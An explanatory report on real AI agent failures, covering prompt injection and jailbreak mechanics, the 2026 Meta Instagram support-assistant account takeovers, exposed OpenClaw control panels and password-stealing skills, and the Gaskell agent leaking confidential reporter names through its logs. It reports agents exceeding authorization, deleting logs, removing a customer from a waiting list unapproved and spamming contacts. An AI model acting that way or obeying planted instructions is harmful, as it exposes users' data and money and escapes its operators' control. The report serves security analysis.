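# AI agent failures in real use: hijacked agents, stolen data, unplanned bills and who was held responsible

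## What an AI agent can do and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending email, resetting a password or making a payment, as well as answering in text. Companies use agents to handle customer support and write software, and individuals use them to sort email, book gym classes and shop. An agent's operator is the person or firm that runs it and gives it instructions and access. Between 2024 and 2026, agents caused people to lose money and data, sometimes because an outsider exploited the agent and sometimes without any attacker involved.

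### A refund, step by step

*Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. The guide contrasts them with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an online shoe shop for a refund because the boots don't fit. The software around the model combines the shop's instructions and the customer's message into a single text, with the instructions first. They allow refunds only within 30 days, up to $150, and to the card that paid. Things can go wrong even at this stage. A dishonest customer may try to talk the model out of the rules. An honest customer may not mention that the order included two pairs of boots and only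 one is too small.

The model now produces a request to look up the order. It can pick the wrong tool or the wrong order number. The lookup has not run yet, because a model by itself only produces text.

A separate program, the tool, carries out the request. It enters the order system with an access token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an account or service without a password. The token belongs to the shop and works for every customer's orders, so some part of the software has to check that the person writing is the person who bought the boots. Without this authorization check, the tool will fetch any order for anyone who asks.

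The result returns to the model as more text: items, prices, an address, and a delivery note that someone typed at checkout. If the note contains instructions for the agent, the model reads those too.

The loop then repeats. The model requests a refund of $140, the payment system issues it and sends a confirmation, and the model writes to the customer. If the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the model gets an error and may issue the refund a second time. Anthropic's guide warns that errors in agents can compound, and it mentions stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds, as a common way to keep control.

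### Four causes

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who talks the model into doing something its instructions or training forbid. For example, the shoe shop's customer might claim to be a manager who is testing the system and is exempt from the $150 limit.

Prompt injection comes from somewhere else. An outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a mail, a web page or that delivery note, and the agent follows them. The person using the agent may be entirely honest, and is often the victim. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. (Some of the literature calls this indirect prompt injection, and keeps "direct" for text that the attacker enters into the conversation.)

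A missing authorization check is an ordinary software fault, and an attacker may be able to exploit it simply by asking. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) describes how its support assistant handed over Instagram accounts in 2026 because it lacked such a check. A check can also fail because it runs at the wrong time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical support agent that checks its access rights only once, at start-up. An attacker who gets into one of its components can keep using those old approvals and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

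The remaining cause, a misread instruction, can happen without an attacker. The agent carries out a request in a way the person did not mean, such as refunding both pairs of boots. In a real case, reported by ABC News in Australia in August 2026, an assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to a notice by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

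The public record suggests that an agent's misreadings can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action, and in 81 of those a real person or firm suffered a consequence. By the paper's breakdown, 34 of the 81 had no attacker. InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, consists of 1,054 cases that all contain an attacker's planted instruction. An agent could pass every case and still misread an ordinary request, for example by refunding the wrong pair of boots.

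In practice, these causes combine. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a scenario in which an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs. The insider used only mild persuasion, which worked because the system didn't check whether they were authorized to have logs deleted.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

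A language model has no built-in division between the shop's rules and a customer's delivery note, which a human clerk would easily tell apart. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says there is "only ever 'next token'" inside the model.

This problem resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database cannot run data as a command. David C argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no way to enforce that separation. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or mark outside text as outside text,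 but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, concludes that these measures reduce the risk without removing it. It adds that the studies behind them used different agents, attacks and standards of success, so their results do not establish a general solution. The survey also reports that in InjecAgent's tests, an agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in roughly one case in four. GPT-4 is an old model, so this figure does not show how current models would perform. But the underlying difficulty remains, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the qualification "if attainable".

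OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), even though it sells a browser agent and would benefit from announcing a fix. One reason is that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people by sounding plausible, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). A filter can look for suspicious commands, but it has much less to go on when a malicious delivery note reads like a routine message from the warehouse.

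### Why permissions matter more than instructions

The shop's rule of "never more than $150" is an instruction, and other text in the model's input can lead it to break the rule. A permission is what an agent's accounts and credentials allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. If the payment system rejects any refund above $150, the agent can't issue one, whether it is jailbroken, steered or confused. A spending cap is also enforced outside the agent, and it stops charges above a set sum.

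David C advises designers of such systems to assume that an attacker who can steer the model has direct access to every tool it can use, and to work out the worst that could follow. The programmer Simon Willison points out that a coding agent able to run commands on a computer can do anything its user could do by running them. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and another programmer, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have no more power than the stranger.

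Security specialists have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little access manipulates a trusted program into using its greater access on their behalf. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the logs look normal afterwards because a trusted account did everything. A thief who steals the agent's access token can use it without going through the model, so any caution the developer trained into the model offers no protection.

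Permissions have limits too, since a $140 refund to the wrong person would still be within the shop's cap. Narrow permissions also make agents less useful, and advice differs on which tasks to give them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic's guide lists customer support, including refunds, as one of two especially promising uses. The two positions are compatible if the refunds are small and someone can reverse them, which again depends on permissions.

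### Who may have to answer for a loss

Suppose the shop's agent has paid $10,000 in false refunds. At least five parties were involved. The model developer trained the language model and influenced how easily it can be manipulated. The vendor sells or hosts the agent product and decided whether it verifies each request. The shop, as operator, wrote the instructions, granted the permissions and could have set a cap. The user made the request, honestly or not. The bank or platform carried out the transaction and might have stopped or reversed it. One party can have several of these roles. For example, someone who runs a personal assistant on a laptop is both operator and user.

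An AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes in *Agentic AI Part II*, and American courts probably won't treat it as a legal person. US law has not settled which of the people and companies behind an agent is liable. The firm expects many of the early disputes to be between businesses and their vendors, each trying to use their contract to shift the loss to the other. Such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators.

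It can also be hard to establish which component or design choice caused an error. If one agent plans, another looks up records and a third makes payments, the logs may be scattered across several systems. A party that cannot reconstruct what happened will struggle to prove that somebody else was at fault.

### How cases become known

Breach notices are among the more reliable sources. Firms file them with public authorities, and the form published by the Maine Attorney General (2026) has fields for the number of people affected and the dates the breach occurred and was discovered. These dates and counts are fairly reliable, though a count may be an upper bound. The account of the cause is less reliable because the firm's own lawyers may write it.

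How much a court record proves depends on the stage the case has reached. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A preliminary ruling is stronger evidence, but it is easy to mistake for a final decision. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, the federal court found in March 2026 only that Amazon was likely to succeed, and the dispute then went to an appeals court.

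Companies hold the most detailed evidence, since developers and operators can record what their own systems did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot examine evidence that companies keep private. Reports to investors provide little of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator. Where a filing did not cover an incident, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

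Posts by victims and bystanders are often the quickest and most detailed accounts, and sometimes the only ones, but their writers have a stake in the story. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that ran up a ruinous cloud bill while trying to scan a network. One section is headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent", which suggests that the writer took part in the events as well as witnessing them. Screenshots, invoices and logs make such a post more credible, as does confirmation from the other side.

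Incident databases collect these failures mostly from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists the filters an event must pass to be included. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise it as a failure of AI. A record must then survive and reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If a shop notices an unusual number of refunds but blames dishonest customers, the incident fails the second filter. The incidents that are included tend to be sudden, dramatic and reported in English. Legal reporting duties do not fill the gaps. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found laws requiring reports of AI incidents only in the European Union, California and New York, and New York's applies only from 2027. The European rules cover selected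 kinds of system, and the two state laws bind only a handful of developers of the most advanced models.

Entries also vary in quality. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. In its entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, both the summary and the reasons for counting the event as an incident are labelled "AI generated". The entry is more useful for finding the articles listed beneath it than as evidence. Kumar and colleagues were stricter, requiring a source and a supporting quotation for every record, although a quotation proves only that somebody made the claim. They disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents.

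Their registry also shows why such a collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 242 were weaknesses that researchers or others had reported or that researchers had demonstrated in a test. Only 3 of those 242 involved harm to anyone. The overall share with real harm is 24 percent, but it rises to 31 percent without the records from a single prolific research website. The registry doesn't record how many agents ran without trouble. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few of the sources included them.

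## Instagram accounts handed over by Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, outsiders used an AI support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner, to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. They did not need to steal passwords or deceive the account owners. US state laws required Meta to notify the authorities, so the case has official dates and a count of the people affected, which many agent failures lack. Meta told the authorities that its tool had worked properly.

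### What Meta let the assistant do

People who lost an Instagram account had trouble getting help long before Meta had an AI assistant. *Class Action Complaint* (2024), which began a lawsuit over earlier hacks, alleges that Meta "decimated" its support team through mass layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023. It cites a letter in which state attorneys general told Meta that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270 to 740 percent in a year. These are one side's claims, but Meta partly conceded the point in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), its 4 December post announcing the assistant, where it wrote that its support "hasn't always met expectations".

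Meta was then testing the assistant only on Facebook, to help people recover an account, change settings or manage a profile. It rolled the assistant out more widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised replies in under five seconds at any hour and said the assistant could act on a user's behalf, including by resetting passwords.

In the March post, Meta described these actions as available on Facebook and, "in the future", on Instagram. It also said it had begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, advertised help with both apps and gave password resets as an example. An Instagram user could hardly have worked out from the post and the product page how much power the assistant had over their account.

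In the same March post, Meta said a different AI system had stopped an account takeover in early tests. The system detected a login from a new location, a password change and edits to the profile, a combination that a human reviewer might have missed. Meta has not publicly explained why no such system caught the hijackings that followed.

### Forty-four days

The fault was in an account recovery system that Meta calls High Touch Support. Locked-out users could ask it to email them a password reset link. In a letter of 5 June 2026 to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta said the system did not properly check whether the email address a person gave was the one tied to the account, so it sent links to addresses that did not match. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login,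 such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, a little over six weeks later. Some reports gave a longer period. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* put it at "nearly seven weeks", and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* called the abuse "months-long". The Decoder may have counted to the date of Meta's letter, which was exactly seven weeks after 17 April.

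The start date is less certain. Quartz (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reported that people on the messaging app Telegram were already discussing the flaw in March, the month of the roll-out. Isaac and Tan (2026) wrote in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, an article for The New York Times, that a group of hackers discovered the bug in May, although a photo caption in the article gives March. The Telegram discussions don't prove that anyone had used the flaw by then, and one group may have found it weeks after another. Still, 17 April is best read as the date of the earliest misuse that Meta has reported, since there may have been earlier misuse.

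Over the weekend of 30–31 May, intruders defaced two prominent accounts with pro-Iranian images and messages, according to the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2026). One was the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and the other belonged to John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Instructions for taking over accounts were spreading on Telegram at the same time. Meta has not said how it discovered the flaw, but the timing suggests that it learned of the problem from the public damage rather than from its own monitoring.

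Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account, the most famous of the reported victims, but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Isaac and Tan treat that hijacking as part of the same episode. But when they list victims from internal Meta documents they had seen, they name the Space Force official and SimpliSafe, a home security company, and not Obama. SecurityWeek and other outlets also list the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

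### The trade in short names

Many of the thieves were probably after short account names, though the defaced accounts got most of the attention. Instagram's earliest users claimed common first names, country names and other short words, and collectors now pay thousands of dollars for them on underground markets. The Next Web describes how thieves used to get such names by deceiving the owner or bribing phone company staff to redirect the owner's number. Meta's assistant made stealing them much easier. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who publicised the method claimed to have seized short names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, but that valuation is their own and they had the names to sell.

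Meta's internal documents give a better indication of the scale. According to Isaac and Tan, intruders took over more than 3,500 accounts and changed their user names. This is worse for the owner than a changed password, because a password reset restores access to the account but does not by itself bring back a name that a thief has moved elsewhere and perhaps sold. Meta's letter to Nebraska describes how the company would secure accounts but doesn't mention returning names.

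### How many people

Early estimates were far too low. Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta’s AI hand over Instagram accounts* put the number of affected accounts in the hundreds, and Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone at first declined to give a number. Meta gave the official figure of 20,225 people when it filed its breach notices at the end of that week. Thirty of them lived in Maine and 37 in Nebraska.

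Meta counted a person if someone had reset their password through the support tool, their account did not have two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized party had probably got in. Meta calls the result an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets. This is plausible because the tool was meant for people who were locked out, and an owner who had lost access to an old email address might have entered a new one and received a reset link through the same flaw.

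The larger figure of 34,000, which Isaac and Tan found in the internal documents, is consistent with this because it covers all affected accounts, 20,000 of which the documents describe as breached. The attackers may have reset the passwords of the other 14,000 without managing to log in, though Isaac and Tan do not say so.

An intruder could have read the owner's private messages and seen their phone number, email address, date of birth and any linked accounts. Meta told the attorneys general that it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at. The count of 20,225 excludes people who had sent those owners private messages, which intruders could also have read. Nobody has published a total for the money lost. According to the Maine filing, Meta did not offer the victims identity theft protection.

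### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication stopped the attackers. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported in early June that they were getting past it. Its main evidence was a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work for Meta, that someone had hacked a secondary account with a four-letter name even though two-factor authentication was on. Meta said in its letter that intruders could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. Hackers who released a video of the method also said that it had failed against every account with two-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security, which concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

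The agreement between Meta and the hackers is fairly strong evidence. People showing off a method have no obvious reason to invent a limit to it, and Meta would be taking a legal risk if it misinformed state attorneys general. The reports also conflict less than they seem to. By Meta's description, two-factor authentication blocked the login but not the password reset. A stranger could therefore still change the password on an account that had it switched on, which would look to the owner like a successful hack. Wong reported such a password change on a main account. If someone did get into the four-letter account, they may have used another method, since thieves were after such names long before the assistant existed.

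Meta's count of 20,225 people includes only those without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether anyone who had it also lost an account through the assistant.

Two-factor authentication probably stopped this particular attack, because Instagram asked for the second proof at login, after the assistant's role had ended, and nothing an attacker wrote to the assistant could remove that step. But it was optional, and at least about 20,000 people whose accounts Meta counted had not turned it on.

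### "Functioned as intended"

In its letter, Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Stone told Isaac and Tan that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Meta's claim may well be right if "the tool" means the part that talks to the user, which received a request for a reset link and passed it on. But in the same letter, Meta places the vulnerability in "an AI-assisted account recovery system", and it took the faulty code out of use by switching off the assistant. So the code was part of the same product, although it was separate from the conversation. Meta was responsible for a failure in either place because it ran the assistant and owned Instagram.

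This failure can reasonably be called an ordinary software fault. Comparing two email addresses is a job for conventional code, which gives the same answer every time. If Meta had made the same mistake in a recovery system behind a plain web form, strangers would still have received the links. The attackers also don't seem to have needed much skill at persuasion, since by most accounts they simply asked. Willison (2026) thought the episode barely counted as prompt injection, and strictly it wasn't, because the attackers typed the request themselves. It was hardly a jailbreak either, if the assistant was only doing what it was built to do.

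The system needed to check whether the address belonged to the account, and Meta already had the information to do so. Making the model more suspicious would not have been a reliable fix, because the model works from what the user types, and an impostor can type the same request as the owner.

Willison was struck that Meta had given a chatbot the ability to skip through the whole recovery process, and advised other companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in a single step. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. He expected many more such attacks.

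Goldin's warning is reasonable in general but fits this case poorly, because the attackers didn't need to persuade the assistant to drop any safeguard. Willison's objection is harder to answer. Account recovery lets somebody in without a password, so security depends on what other proof of identity the service requires. Meta let the assistant trigger a password reset and relied on a separate check to catch impostors. Unless the bug was introduced after launch, one test with a wrong address should have exposed it.

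Automation also affected the scale. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over 44 days, although the real pace was probably uneven. Human staff would have struggled to make the same mistake that often without anyone noticing. Still, impostors have long talked human support staff into giving them access, as Goldin pointed out, so The Next Web is too generous to the old system when it argues that a human agent would have verified the person's identity. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security describes recovery at Instagram as weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, which was miserable for owners but also slowed down thieves.

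Meta told Isaac and Tan that, because of its agents, 30 percent more users in the US and Canada had recovered hacked accounts in the previous year. This is weak evidence in favor of the assistant that failed. Meta had already reported a very similar figure in a December 2025 post, a rise of more than 30 percent in the "relative success rate" of recovery, when the support assistant was still in testing and only on Facebook. The post attributed the rise to changes that included clearer guidance, simpler verification and better recognition of familiar devices. A relative rise is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, which the post does not give. If 10 percent of owners used to succeed, a 30 percent improvement would bring that to only 13 percent.

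On the evidence so far, Meta is probably right that the immediate cause was a missing check, which let strangers into accounts. Its critics are right that this does not excuse the design, because Meta chose to connect the assistant to password resets, and that let anyone exploit the missing check by asking the assistant.

The failure doesn't rule out using AI in account recovery. Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to make the system compare addresses before it starts any reset. With that check in place, an assistant that believed an impostor could only send a link to an address already on the account. But some people who are locked out have also lost their old email address, and a strict comparison would turn them away. According to the blog that Krebs on Security quotes, replacing a lost address was one of the jobs Meta wanted the assistant to handle. Helping these people requires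 some other proof, such as the optional selfie video that Meta mentioned in December. If the assistant judges that proof, Goldin's worry about persuasion becomes serious.

### After the fix

On 1 June Stone announced that Meta had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. The next day more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Wong described two incidents after the announcement. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, said someone had hacked one of her accounts, which had a five-letter name, Android Authority reported.

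Meta gave a different account in its letter, writing that on the day of the discovery it disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link issued through the faulty path. According to the letter, it then required a security check on all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords.

Some of the later reports may describe thefts from before 31 May that owners noticed only later. Others may result from Meta's clean-up, since Stone had warned that people might receive password reset notices or have to answer security questions. Names on sale in June could have been stolen in May, and sellers benefit from saying they can still get more. None of this refutes Wong's account, which places both incidents after the announced fix. The reports give reason to doubt that the problem ended completely on 31 May, but they don't show that the same flaw was still open.

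Some victims said they had no way to reach a human about their problem, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report on the hijackings. One user wrote that they spent six hours looking for human support while Meta's assistant gave them four broken links in a row, according to CPO Magazine.

In the first days of June, some users received security alerts that told them about suspicious activity and asked them to reset their passwords. Formal notice took longer. The Maine Attorney General's page gives the date of notification as 19 June, nine weeks after the first reported misuse. *this week in security* reported on 6 June that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people, but in its letter of 5 June Meta said only that it intended to send notices as soon as practical.

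Besides the address check, Meta promised a "comprehensive review" of similar recovery systems across its platforms. Documents that Isaac and Tan saw show a narrower internal decision, to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". That decision is consistent with Meta's public letter if the experiment was the tool that Meta told the attorneys general it had disabled, but Meta has not publicly said whether it was. Either way, the rest of the support assistant stayed available. In the same weeks, Meta was introducing an agent that other companies can use to book appointments and complete transactions with their own customers.

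As of early December 2026, there was no clear public record of a lawsuit over this breach, a regulator's penalty or a relaunch of the tool. Stone said in June that Meta was notifying regulators, but such notices are legally required and do not establish fault. ClassActionU, a website about class actions, invited affected users to check whether they could join a lawsuit, but this does not show that anyone had filed one. The 2024 complaint about Meta's support concerns earlier hacks.

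## Personal agents on OpenClaw that exposed their owners' data

OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own machines, connect to a language model and give access to their mail, files and accounts. Nobody can switch it off for everyone at once, as Meta could with its assistant that gave away Instagram accounts. In early 2026, tens of thousands of owners left their agents' control panels reachable from the public internet, criminals published add-ons that installed password-stealing software, and a website built for the agents left its whole database open.

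### Why owners gave it so much access

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program in November 2025, and a post on the tech-news site Hacker News drew attention to it in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*. The original name, Clawdbot, was a pun on Anthropic's Claude, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by Censys, a firm that scans the internet for exposed machines. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, then OpenClaw a few days later. Reports from those weeks use all three names.

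People liked OpenClaw because it could send mail, read messages, buy concert tickets and book restaurants (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*). Owners could also customise it almost without limit. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Goldman. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* adds that users wanted its persistent memory, which carries information from one task to later ones.

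An agent needs access to do these jobs, so owners connected their mailboxes, calendars and messaging apps. Many also gave it API keys, the access tokens for paid services such as OpenAI's models. Anyone who copies a key can use the service at the owner's expense. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the computer's owner, and by default its main session does not run in a sandbox, which would limit the files and programs it could reach. Unless the owner changed this setup, the agent could do roughly everything the owner could do on that machine.

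Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Goldman that this access makes such agents more interesting and more dangerous. Shea-Blymyer thought that the project was trying to keep its users alert, but that most average users probably would not fully understand the security problems.

### Control panels on the open internet

Owners chat with their OpenClaw agent and change its settings through a web page called the control panel. According to Censys, only the computer that runs the agent can open this page by default. The project's documentation recommends an encrypted connection for anyone who needs to open the page from elsewhere, but some owners put it directly on the public internet instead.

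On 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of these panels. According to MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, the researcher could read stored credentials for the services connected to the agents and get the agents to act by typing into the chat.

Larger counts soon followed. The OECD entry on OpenClaw lists over 1,800 exposed instances, or running copies, with no counting method. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000, at 28,663 internet addresses. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports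 that the firm's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

These counts can't be read as one trend, because Cruz added up almost two weeks of sightings, while Censys reported what it could see on one day. The 135,000 was sharply higher than counts published earlier the same day. A jump that fast more probably means that the scan had covered more of the internet, though Constantinescu took it as a sign of alarming growth.

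CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes a sharp drop in exposure from the February peak and cites a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March. That count was still almost three times what Censys had found at the end of January.

Censys found that most of the publicly reachable panels it saw in January required an access token to view anything. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) says that 63 percent of connected instances had no authentication, but it takes that figure from a news article. Censys examined the panels itself, so its description is the better guide to January, although it gives no percentage and the share without authentication may have changed as more people installed the software.

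A locked panel could still have other weaknesses. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could run commands on the host computer and take it over in 12,812 of the OpenClaw instances it counted. In late January, OpenClaw patched a flaw that let attackers seize an agent when the victim opened a link to a malicious web page. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* said researchers had demonstrated this attack, but there was no confirmed widespread exploitation.

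For most of these instances, the public evidence shows that data was accessible, not that anyone took it. But the researcher in MITRE's account did read real credentials, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that some owners were leaking API keys through their panels. SecurityScorecard also correlated 549 exposed instances with previous breaches, though those breaches may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw. The OECD's AI-generated entry mentions scams through hijacked accounts but describes no particular victim. There is no public count of owners whose data was stolen through an open panel.

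Censys found that the default setting keeps the panel private. Most owners who exposed their panels had changed something, perhaps to reach their agent from a phone or because they had put it on a rented server. That makes it hard to blame the exposure on "convenience-first defaults", as SecurityScorecard did in Constantinescu's account. The criticism is fairer when applied to the missing sandbox, which determined how much an intruder could do after getting in.

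### Add-ons that installed password stealers

OpenClaw users extend their agents with skills, add-ons that let an agent do things like control smart-home devices or follow cryptocurrency prices. Most come from ClawHub, the project's marketplace. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and found that 341, about 12 percent, were malicious. Of these, 335 used a fake prerequisite to install Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Apple computers.

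Other firms examined different samples. Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17 percent of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed credentials, TechInformed reported. Snyk's figure is not comparable with the other two, because a careless author can expose a password by accident.

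According to Unit 42, OpenClaw did not separate a skill from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill could act through accounts the agent was already logged in to without having to break into them. MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers published a poisoned skill and exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make it look trustworthy. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, though because the marketplace was manipulated, that count is not a reliable measure of how many real people downloaded it.

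Theft is much more likely here than with the open panels, because criminals published these skills in order to steal. MITRE rates attacks through third-party skills as "realized", but most of the other techniques in its OpenClaw investigation as only "demonstrated". Anyone who installed Atomic Stealer on a Mac probably lost passwords. But Koi counted skills rather than victims, and some of the malicious skills may never have been installed.

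### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, opened on 27 January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code. Four days after the launch, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. As at Meta, an authorization check was missing, because the database lacked the rules that should have limited what each visitor could see.

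Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists the exposed data as 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The tokens were for Moltbook itself, although Fortune (2026) described them as API keys for 1.5 million agents, which could suggest keys to paid AI services. A thief could have used them to post as any agent on the site, but not to open its owner's mailbox. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner.

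The private messages were more dangerous because some contained OpenAI keys in plain text, which a thief could have used to run up charges on the owners' accounts. Wiz doesn't say how many messages contained keys.

Any outsider could also edit any post on the site, as Wiz confirmed by altering one. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in a popular one to attempt prompt injection on every agent that read it.

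Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last of several fixes was in place at 01:00, just over three hours later. Wiz says it deleted everything it had read. It reports no theft, but doesn't describe looking for any. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had found the same hole independently, so at least two parties got in during the site's first five days, and a third could have done so without telling anyone.

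### Gaskell and the reporters' names

Agents can also send things they shouldn't when no one has hacked them. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave an OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

In March 2026, an agent called Gaskell emailed a Semafor reporter to promote a tech networking event. Gaskell ran on OpenClaw with an Anthropic model and was one of seven agents organising the event, with three people overseeing them. When the reporter wrote back to see what it would do, it supplied the first 100 digits of pi. Gaskell had also offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters, but it refused to give the Semafor reporter a list of them, writing that the list was "confidential outreach strategy"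 and not something the team shared externally.

The reporter then asked Gaskell for the raw logs of its actions. Gaskell sent them, and they included the names of reporters it had contacted and some of its emails with them.

Semafor doesn't say where the rule about media lists came from. The operators may have written it into Gaskell's instructions, or the model may have learned it from public relations writing. Either way, no part of the system outside the model enforced it.

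Such a rule depends on the model recognising each request that falls under it. "Who else did you contact?" obviously does, but a request for logs sounds technical, even though the logs contained the same names. To keep the names confidential, the model would have had to check the logs before sending them, detect that they revealed the media list, and refuse as it had before, although the request looked quite different. A model might do this correctly most of the time, but a curious stranger can keep rephrasing the question and needs only one failure to get the names.

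*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) uses the term "context leakage" for the unauthorized disclosure of private information from the material an agent is working with. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), based on more than 1,200 rounds of adversarial interaction, found that the agents put too much weight on "fulfilling the user request" and too little on what the request might lead to. Gaskell's case is slightly worse because the reporter wasn't its user, only someone it had emailed.

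"Jailbreak" seems too strong a word, because the reporter did little to get Gaskell to break its rule. The more basic fault was that nothing checked whether the request for the logs was authorized.

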